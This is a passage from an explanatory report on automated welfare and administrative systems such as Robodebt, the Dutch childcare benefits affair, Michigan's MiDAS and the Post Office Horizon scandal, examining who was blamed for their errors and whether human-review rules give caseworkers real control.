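Ministers first cast suspicion on benefit recipients. Tudge told the media that he was "cracking down" on people who broke the rules, and the Royal Commission found that he knew the public was confusing fraud with innocent overpayment. When recipients complained in early 2017, the government counterattacked in the media and singled some of them out. The Commission called Tudge's use of information about recipients an abuse of power.

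The Commission reported in July 2023 and placed most of the responsibility on ministers and senior public servants. Scott Morrison, the social services minister when Robodebt began and later prime minister, had read that averaging would need a change in the law. The proposal he then took to the Cabinet said that no change was needed. The Commission found that he allowed the Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask about the contradiction. It was less critical of Marise Payne, then the minister for human services, because it thought she was entitled to trust the assurance in the proposal.

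After a disciplinary inquiry, the Australian Public Service Commission announced in September 2024 that 12 people had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times. Campbell accounted for 12 of these breaches and her successor, Renée Leon, for 13. The other ten had held middle-management or more senior jobs. The inquiry did not find against any frontline official, and the commissioner contrasted senior officials' failures with cases where frontline staff "properly raised their concerns but were not listened to".

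One kind of breach was setting deadlines without considering staff's capacity or the quality of their work. The Australian inquiry thus treated an unreasonable time limit as misconduct by the person who set it, whereas Imran's agency warned him for missing an error in twelve minutes.

The findings had limited consequences. Investigators recommended reprimands, fines or demotions for the four people who still worked in the public service, but one retired before the penalty took effect. Nobody could penalize those who had already left, including the former department heads Campbell and Leon, but for five years they must disclose the finding if asked when they apply for government work. The inquiry named only Campbell and Leon, partly so that the others could rebuild their careers.

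Some managers had also tried to pass responsibility down. According to the broadcaster SBS, the disciplinary inquiry's report described senior staff who gave junior staff unsustainable workloads and then deflected accountability. This is the best evidence in the Robodebt case for the critics' view. Without an investigation, outsiders might have heard only those managers' account.

### What the corruption inquiry found

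The Royal Commission also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). They were Morrison and five public servants, according to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*. On March 11, 2026, NACC (2026) announced that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials at the Department of Social Services while they helped prepare the Cabinet proposal in 2015, and that in 2017 Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government.

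Neither will face a criminal trial as a result. The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* explains that important admissions the two made under its investigative powers are not admissible in a criminal court, and that the remaining evidence was not strong enough to refer either of them to prosecutors.

The anti-corruption body cleared Morrison and attributed his failure to notice the misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments, according to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*. This is compatible with the Royal Commission's criticism, since a minister can fail to ask an obvious question without being corrupt. But a politician who wants to avoid responsibility can quote the anti-corruption body's finding and leave out the Royal Commission's criticism.

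The investigations disagreed about Campbell. The Royal Commission concluded that she had known the Cabinet proposal was misleading and stayed silent, and that she later told staff to stop preparing legal advice. The disciplinary inquiry, which examined the evidence afresh, did not uphold allegations that she misled the Cabinet or stopped the advice. Even with thousands of documents, it can be much harder to establish what a senior official knew than to find out which officer processed a debt.

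### Who paid for Robodebt

The Royal Commission also changed how much victims received. The government had settled a class action in 2021 for about $112 million. The inquiry then made public many documents that the victims' lawyers had not seen, and these supported a new claim of misfeasance in public office. To win, the victims would have had to prove that officials knew the scheme was unlawful, or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was, and that they knew about or recklessly ignored the likely harm.

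The claim concerned five senior officials, including the head of the Department of Human Services and its chief lawyer. No court has ruled on it, because the government agreed to a new settlement, which Beach approved on June 23, 2026. The government will pay up to $548.5 million more, including $475 million in compensation. Most people who choose a fixed payment will get $1,000 or $1,750, and people with evidence of greater harm can ask for an individual assessment. Some people bereaved by deaths connected to a Robodebt can also claim.

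According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the lawyers running the scheme expected to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and to begin paying individual claims in mid-2028. Some victims will therefore be paid more than a decade after receiving their debt.

The Robodebt settlement compensates victims with money from the public, including the victims themselves, and does not require any minister or official to pay. A win at trial might not have changed that, since the victims were asking the court to hold the government liable for its officials' conduct.

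### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefit in advance and checked later whether parents were entitled to it. For years, parents who had failed to pay a small part of their childcare costs, or could not document them, might have to return the whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. The authority also treated many of these parents as fraudsters and denied them a normal repayment plan.

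From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to help choose which benefit applications to check. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that an official reviewed the applications with the highest scores without being told why they had scored high. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority found this discriminatory and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

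The officials who reviewed these cases had more power than Australia's compliance officers, because they could ask for documents and judge the answers. But they worked under a strict reading of the law that the highest Dutch administrative court upheld until October 2019. A sympathetic reviewer could look harder for a missing receipt, but could do little to reduce a repayment that was out of proportion to the mistake. The risk model was only part of the problem. Fraud teams also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected the agency that arranged their childcare.

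As in Australia, an official had objected internally. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote in a memo that the authority had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice. That year the National Ombudsman criticized the authority's treatment of more than 200 families.

Political responsibility moved upward in stages. In November 2019 an official advisory committee found that the authority had shown institutional bias against parents, and the junior finance minister, Menno Snel, resigned the next month. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee's report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, criticized ministers, civil servants, Parliament and the courts. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's whole cabinet resigned on January 15, 2021. An election was already due in March, and Rutte led the next government.

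Civil servants came closest to being punished in May 2020, when the finance ministry asked prosecutors to look into possible discrimination and extortion by the tax authority. Prosecutors announced in January 2021 that they would not open a criminal investigation. They saw no grounds for suspecting individual officials of these crimes, and the authority had immunity as part of the state. The government promised at least €30,000, again from taxpayers, to each parent it recognized as a victim.

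The Dutch case does not fit the idea of a moral crumple zone well. Reviewers lacked information and had limited authority, so they could have been blamed unfairly, but the main inquiries did not single them out. The prosecutors' decision protected both the reviewers and their superiors.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. It looked for differences between what claimants and employers had reported. It could also spread a claimant's earnings evenly over three months, producing the same kind of false discrepancy as Robodebt. The system sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer checked. If they did not reply within ten days, MiDAS could issue a fraud finding without any official reviewing the case. The penalty was up to four times the supposed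 overpayment.

The state later reviewed the fraud findings made between October 2013 and August 2015. MiDAS alone had decided 40,195 cases, and about 85 percent of those findings were wrong. Officials had played some part in another 22,589 cases, and about 44 percent of those findings were wrong. That works out to roughly 34,000 false findings by the computer alone and 10,000 with an official involved.

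The lower rate does not prove that officials caught half of the system's errors, because they may have handled different kinds of cases. But the second group does show that human involvement was a poor safeguard. This group is also the place to look for moral crumple zones, because an official's part in a false finding could have made it seem like the official's mistake, even if the software had produced the accusation.

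The lawsuits were mostly against those above frontline officials. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, claimants argued that the agency had taken their money without a fair process. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in July 2022 that people could seek damages from the state for this kind of constitutional violation, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement that October.

In *Cahoo*, another group of claimants sued agency officials and companies that had worked on the system. The officials argued that they had qualified immunity, which protects American public employees from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right. In January 2019 a federal appeals court rejected this defense against the claim that the officials had denied people a fair process, but it did not decide whether they had done so. The case gives reason to doubt that blame always stops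 at the agency, because the personal liability of employees was at issue, as well as the liability of the vendors.

### A South African grant with no caseworker

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant shows who gets the blame when no official makes the decision. The grant, worth 370 rand (about US$23) a month, is for people with almost no income. From 2022, people could apply only online, and the government relied on automated checks of bank accounts and official databases. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) explains that the check could treat any bank deposit as income, even a loan or money held for someone else. The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022.

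Rejected applicants could appeal only online. According to Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, the groups challenging the system told the court that the databases wrongly excluded people 33 percent of the time and that 99 percent of appeals failed. These figures come from one side of a lawsuit, but if they are even roughly right, the appeals process corrected very few of the errors.

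Two organizations, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, took the government to court in 2023. In January 2025 the High Court found several of the grant's regulations unconstitutional, including those that authorized the automated checks. Judge Leonard Twala said the system's design had an "ulterior purpose" to exclude people (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant system design has 'ulterior purpose' to exclude people*).

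The government appealed. At the hearing on August 25, 2026, it argued that expanding the grant as the High Court had ordered could cost up to 139 billion rand a year (Damons, 2026, *South Africa*). The judges asked whether online-only applications unfairly excluded people without phones or internet access. They had not ruled by November 25, when the social development department said it could not finalize its basic income support policy until they did (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*).

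Because no caseworker was involved, people argued about the rules, the databases and the budget. Green hoped for this kind of debate when he proposed that leaders should have to justify a system. Removing caseworkers protected staff from unfair blame but did not help claimants, because rejected applicants had nobody who could look at a bank statement and see that a deposit was a loan.

### The Post Office's Horizon software

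The clearest example of a moral crumple zone comes from outside the benefits system. Britain's Post Office began introducing Horizon, accounting software from Fujitsu, into its branches in 1999. Sub-postmasters ran many of these branches as independent businesses. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office generally held the sub-postmaster liable for it. Many paid out of their own savings.

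Some of the shortfalls were software errors. The sub-postmasters could count the cash but could not inspect the program or see the central records that might have revealed a fault. Many said the Post Office's helpline staff told them nobody else was having the same problem. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data, and the Post Office brought most of the prosecutions.

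English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. A sub-postmaster therefore had to cast doubt on a system that only the Post Office and Fujitsu could examine. The presumption resembles the aviation standards that Elish criticized, because both treated the person as the more likely cause of a failure from the outset.

A group of 555 claimants, most of them sub-postmasters, took the Post Office to court, and in December 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021. In 2024, after a television drama had made the case famous, Parliament passed a law that overturned hundreds more. The government has paid more than £1 billion in compensation, and a Fujitsu executive told Parliament that the company had a moral obligation to contribute. The Post Office's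 former chief executive, Paula Vennells, lost a royal honor.

Sub-postmasters, unlike benefits officers, were liable for the money in their branches, so a software error looked like theft by the operator. When a benefits system makes a mistake, the missing money usually appears to be in the claimant's hands. This may explain much of the difference in who was blamed, because an agency that trusts its software will suspect whoever seems to have gained from the discrepancy, and that is rarely the caseworker.

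### Whom the public blames

Public reactions to a single bad decision may differ from an inquiry's findings. Survey experiments can test these reactions by giving people versions of a story that differ in one detail. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (2024), by Adam Ozer, Philip Waggoner and Ryan Kennedy, reports two such experiments, in which representative samples of Americans read about a judge who either agreed or disagreed with an algorithm's advice.

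The researchers expected people to blame the judge less for following the algorithm and more for rejecting it. Neither effect appeared overall, and advice from an algorithm made no significant difference compared with advice from other sources. Some groups did react differently. For example, people who generally trusted elites blamed the judge more for disagreeing with the algorithm, and people who thought the judge was avoiding responsibility blamed the judge more for agreeing with it.

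These results count against the assumption, in the worked example of the screener, that following a default reduces blame and overriding one increases it. They do not completely refute it, because officials may fear their managers, a newspaper or a lawsuit more than they fear the average member of the public, and they may act on that fear even if it is exaggerated.

An experiment about doctors found more support for the assumption. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose choice of drug dose had harmed a patient. When a computer had recommended the standard dose, people judged the doctor more favorably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended an unusual dose, rejecting the advice and giving the standard dose did not similarly improve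 their view of the doctor.

Ordinary people can judge a doctor against medicine's standard of care without considering the computer's advice. Call screeners often have no equally clear standard, because reasonable colleagues may disagree about the same family. The algorithm's advice might therefore matter more when people judge a screener, but neither experiment tested this.

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), by Edmond Awad and colleagues, provides evidence closer to Elish's argument. They asked people about crashes in which a human and an automated system shared control of a car. When both had made a mistake, people blamed the human more. The finding fits the public reaction to the Uber crash better than the reaction to Robodebt, where the public learned about hundreds of thousands of similar errors and never saw an individual officer in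 control.

### Where the blame went

| Case | Official's part in the error | First blamed | Later held responsible | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Staff processed debts but could not reject averaging | Claimants | Ministers, senior officials and the government | New settlement of up to A$548.5 million, a few penalties for serving staff |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Officials reviewed high scores without knowing the reasons | Parents and childcare agencies | Ministers, civil servants, Parliament and courts | Cabinet resigned, state compensated parents, no criminal investigation |
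| MiDAS | None in most cases, some part in others | Claimants | The state agency | State paid $20 million to settle *Bauserman* |
| South African grant | None at the point of decision | Applicants, whom the system treated as having income | The government, in a ruling under appeal | No appeal judgment by November 25, 2026 |
| Horizon | Sub-postmasters entered and balanced the accounts | Sub-postmasters | The Post Office, with the software at fault | More than 900 convictions, later over £1 billion in compensation |

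Only Horizon fully fits the claim that the nearest operator takes the blame. Robodebt fits in part, because some managers tried to pass responsibility to overloaded staff, but the formal findings placed it higher up. In the Dutch and Michigan cases, some of the conditions for blaming reviewers were present, such as reviewers having too little information, but there is no clear evidence that they were the main people blamed. The South African system had no reviewer to blame.

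This is roughly what we would expect in benefits systems from Elish's comparison with the Therac-25, but it does not rule out unfair blame in child protection.

The other half of the critics' claim, that designers and senior officials escape, has more support. Two Australian department heads broke the code of conduct 25 times between them and could not be penalized. Two officials whom investigators found corrupt will not be prosecuted on the present evidence. The Dutch prime minister resigned but later returned to office. Public money covered most or all of each completed settlement. The people at the top answered for the failures more than frontline staff did, but few of them suffered much for it.

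Those higher up were seldom formally blamed without outside pressure, though a full public inquiry was not always necessary. Lawsuits provided the pressure in Michigan and South Africa, and a court exposed Horizon's faults before the main public inquiry took evidence. In Australia, litigation ended the use of averaging, but the Royal Commission supplied most of the evidence about individuals. Dutch ministers resigned only after official committees had reported.

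Each of these cases involved thousands of people, who could compare their experiences, find lawyers and attract reporters. An officer like Imran, with one wrong suspension and one written warning, is unlikely to get an inquiry. If agencies punish caseworkers for a system's mistakes, they probably do so most often in cases too small for anyone outside the office to investigate.

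## Whether human-review rules give the reviewer real control

An officer like Imran would have less need of an inquiry if a human-review rule had helped him catch the mistake. Such rules usually give an officer the authority to change a result, but whether the officer can use it depends on the workload, the information on the screen and how managers react when staff disagree with the system.

### Seven minutes per file

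If an agency gives each officer 60 files in a seven-hour day, the officer has seven minutes per file, including the time spent opening it, reading the score and recording a decision.

Suppose a glance at the file takes three minutes and a proper check of the records behind the score takes 20. If the officer properly checks x files and glances at the rest, then

20x + 3(60 − x) = 420

so x is about 14, and the other 46 files get a glance. The officer has to decide which 14 to check, and the quickest guide is the score itself. A score that looks odd may get a proper check, but Ruth's 87 looked like any other high score.

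Cutting the caseload to 40 would raise the number of proper checks only to about 18. The officer could properly check every file only with a caseload of 21 a day or fewer. An agency that bought a system to save staff time may not want to give up that much of the saving. More time would not have been enough for Imran, because he could have looked at his screen for 20 minutes without finding the payroll records.

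### How courts recognize a token review

Courts have mostly looked at how an organization arranges the work. The SCHUFA ruling depended on how strongly the lender relied on the credit score, and the Austrian ruling depended partly on the employment advisers' training and monitoring.

These are sensible things to look for, but they don't measure how many wrong results a reviewer catches. An adviser could interview every job seeker and still approve most of the system's errors. Spatola cites Ruschemeier and Hondrich's argument that the legal line between automated and human decisions is too simple, because automation bias can distort a decision that a person formally controls. A court that took this seriously would want evidence about errors, which usually only the agency can collect.

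### Australia's aged-care assessments

In Australia's aged-care system, the law makes an official called an assessment delegate responsible for deciding each older person's funding level, but the delegate has no choice about the result. The delegate must follow "criteria, methods or procedures prescribed by the rules", according to internal emails in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026). Those rules set out the algorithm, so a law that required only a human decision-maker would change nothing.

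Officials told a Senate inquiry that the government had decided before the 2024–25 budget to remove the assessors' override, The Medical Republic reported. About a year after that budget, the department was still promising assessors an override in its guidance. Lynda Henderson, who served on the working group that helped design the tool, called the final system a betrayal of the group's intentions, according to HelloCare (2026).

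An override would be useful because the tool can go wrong in many ways. According to Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire*, the tool combines 11 assessment instruments, each with its own errors, and no studies have measured how well the combined result predicts the services people receive or their outcomes. If each instrument were right 95 percent of the time and their errors were independent, all 11 would be right for 57 percent of people. An error would not always change the funding level, but an assessor who has met the person is well placed to notice when one does.

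On October 26, 2026, the Commonwealth Ombudsman published a finding that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the Ombudsman confirmed the central complaint that assessors cannot replace a result even when they think it is clinically inappropriate. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a Senate committee has since called for immediate changes to the law to let them do so.

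The Ombudsman can recommend changes but cannot order them. The government expects to introduce a review process for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. Unless assessors can start a review themselves, they will still have to pass on results they believe are wrong.

### Universal Credit in Britain

In November 2026, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions was testing a model for Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. The model helps choose which claims staff should review. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026), the department said staff would make all the decisions, while researchers warned that the model could put some claimants at a disadvantage.

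The staff who do these reviews seem to have far more time than Imran. Peter Schofield, the department's most senior civil servant, told Parliament's spending watchdog that about 6,000 agents worked on the reviews and that the department had looked at 900,000 cases in the previous year (Public Accounts Committee, *Tackling fraud and error in benefit expenditure 2024-25*, 2025). That is 150 cases per agent, or about ten hours for each case if an agent works 220 seven-hour days a year. This is a rough estimate, partly because the department was still expanding the program.

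Around 2,600 of the agents worked for an outside company, Teleperformance, and had to hand some decisions back to the department's own staff. Those staff may therefore have had no contact with the claimant and could depend heavily on someone else's notes.

The department told the committee more about an older model, which flags possible fraud in requests for advances, early payments that claimants later repay. Caseworkers receive the flagged requests mixed with others chosen at random, and do not know which are which. Neil Couling, the official in charge of tackling fraud, said this keeps caseworkers from looking out for fraud just because they know a case has been flagged.

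Hiding the flag from caseworkers should reduce automation bias, because they cannot defer to a flag they cannot see. But this depends on the mix of flagged and unflagged requests. If 95 of every 100 requests were flagged, caseworkers would soon learn to treat them all as suspicious. Hiding the flag also leaves a caseworker who thinks the model is picking the wrong people with little evidence to show a manager.

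Auditors found that the model referred too many older claimants and people from other countries. Couling explained that pensioners and people from abroad usually cannot claim Universal Credit, so the model also flagged those who legitimately could. Sarah Olney, a member of the committee, pointed out that the excess began at age 45, well below pension age. Couling said the department was retraining the model. Until that works, the same groups would still face extra checks even if caseworkers approved every legitimate request.

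In a letter after the hearing, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, Schofield (2025) wrote that agents had rejected about 7,000 high-risk requests that the model identified over three years. Schofield did not give the total number of requests the model flagged. Agents would have cleared 30 percent of the flags if there were 10,000, or 93 percent if there were 100,000.

Local councils have less organized arrangements. Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Lines*, interviewed 17 people involved with AI in British public services, mainly about tools that write or summarize text. Interviewees described a "liability mismatch", in which the people formally responsible for oversight are not the ones with the authority or ability to act.

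One interviewee recalled a social worker who asked Microsoft's Copilot to summarize an assessment and got a summary that said something completely different. If she had not read the summary, the interviewee said, the person might not have received the right care plan. This is a single secondhand story, and the error was relatively easy to catch because anyone with the original assessment could check the summary against it. Lyu and colleagues also found that councils rarely discussed error rates or counted near misses, so they may not learn much from the errors that reviewers catch.

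### Measures that could increase control

Evidence from Douglas County gives some support to asking officials for their own judgment before they see a score. Teams there that judged first mostly kept to their decisions, but the trial did not compare this order with the reverse, so it cannot show how much the order mattered. In Spatola's experiments, people came to rely more on systems that gave direct answers than on systems that supported their own thinking. When the system later gave wrong guidance, those who had come to rely on it were worse at noticing even obvious errors. Judging first should help to prevent this, but officials need enough information in the file to form a view, and Imran could not have formed one of Ruth's case from a single income total.

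Explanations are a less reliable remedy. According to Spatola, a Stanford analysis found that explanations reduce overreliance only under certain conditions, such as when checking the explanation is easier than doing the task alone and people have a reason to check. Tschiatschek and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct.

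An agency can also put files with deliberately wrong scores into the queue and count how many its staff catch. It has to stop these decisions before they affect anyone. Allegheny County ran such a test by accident when its software displayed wrong scores, and the results were far more informative than the override rate. A test in the first week could miss the decline in attention that Spatola warns about.

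Tests with planted errors measure an office's performance more precisely than one officer's. An officer who catches the errors in six out of ten planted files could have a true success rate from about 26 to 88 percent. If 40 officers each review ten such files and catch 240 of the 400 errors, the office's rate is probably between 55 and 65 percent. Using these tests to punish individuals would therefore be unfair, and it would also discourage honesty. A poor result gives reviewers more control only if the agency responds by changing the caseload, the screen or the system.

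Requiring officers to log their reasons mostly documents their approval of the algorithm's recommendations. It does not give them any information or time to review those recommendations. Even if officers must give reasons for both accepting and rejecting a recommendation, the log mainly helps an agency prove that an officer made the decision, unless somebody reads the reasons and is willing to act on them.

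Some of Allegheny County's staff felt pressure to agree with the tool, which suggests that protecting staff who disagree would give them more control. A written promise of protection may not remove that pressure. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026), a British parliamentary report, warned that hype about digital government encourages civil servants to believe that over-optimism will be rewarded more than honesty.

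None of this would let Imran fix the payroll assumption for the next claimant, because staff would also need a way to suspend part of the system. One officer should not be able to stop a national benefits program, but an agency could agree to pause a default for a type of case when, say, five officers report the same fault in a month. The officers who saw the problem with Robodebt could only warn people who were free to ignore them. Suspension also puts pressure on the vendor. An interviewee in Lyu and colleagues' study described councils as "at the mercy of vendors", who did not always act on feedback promptly.

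Feedback on outcomes could also help staff recognize errors, though it would take longer. A benefits office could send each officer the tribunal decisions on their cases, so Imran would learn from Ruth's appeal that two payroll sources do not always mean two jobs. Child-protection staff get less balanced feedback. An investigation can reveal a false alarm within weeks, but a screener who closes a report usually hears about it again only if something goes wrong. Staff who hear mainly about tragedies would learn to investigate too readily, so an agency should also follow up a random sample of closed reports.

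Most of the evidence for protected disagreement, suspension and feedback is indirect, because it comes from offices that lacked them. Tschiatschek and colleagues note that much of the research on automated decisions does not specify whether the human reviewer can change the result.

### What an agency would have to publish

In October 2026 Ben Spencer, a Conservative member of Parliament, asked the Department for Work and Pensions how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023. He also asked what share of these were upheld and what the rates were among groups protected by equality law. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the department replied that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" and gave no rates.

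That may be literally true, because a caseworker reviews the advances model's output before any investigation. But having a human reviewer also gave the department a reason not to say how often its models are wrong.

Couling told the spending watchdog that comparisons between groups can mislead, because fraudsters may pretend to be disabled to get more money, and a model that finds them will appear to target disabled people. The department has committed to publishing an analysis of its models' results, but not how they find cases. His argument is a good reason to publish more about the results. If the model is finding impostors, many of the flagged claimants who say they are disabled will turn out to have false claims. Most will have genuine claims if the model is unfairly targeting disabled people.

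Spencer's figures would be better evidence about the model than about its reviewers. To show that its reviewers exercise control, an agency needs to know what share of the model's wrong recommendations they override and what share of its correct ones. Control, in this sense, is the first share minus the second. The difference is zero for reviewers who override at random, however often they override.

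An agency can estimate these rates by checking a sample. Suppose staff accept 610 of 1,000 flags and override 390. Experienced officers re-examine 100 of each, using the full records and without knowing the original decision, and find that 10 of the accepted flags and 40 of the overridden ones were wrong. At those rates, staff accepted 61 wrong flags and overrode 156, so they caught 72 percent of the wrong flags. They also overrode 234 of the 783 correct ones, or 30 percent. The difference of 42 percentage points would be good evidence that the staff were using judgment, although 234 mistaken overrides might still worry the agency.

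Other figures would help outsiders understand the result.

| Figure to publish | What it would help outsiders judge |
|---|---|
| Files per officer per day, and time spent on accepted and overridden results | Whether staff could have checked the files properly |
| Both override rates for each group of claimants | Whether review protects some people better than others |
| Share of planted errors caught, by length of time using the system | Whether attention declines |
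| Faults reported by staff, and the time taken to fix or suspend each one | Whether staff can affect the system as well as single cases |
| Disciplinary action after accepted and overridden results | Whether disagreeing is riskier than agreeing |

A small agency might have to combine several years of disciplinary cases to avoid identifying anyone. Agencies could publish most of the other figures every year without revealing how a model selects cases, information the British department wants to keep from fraudsters.
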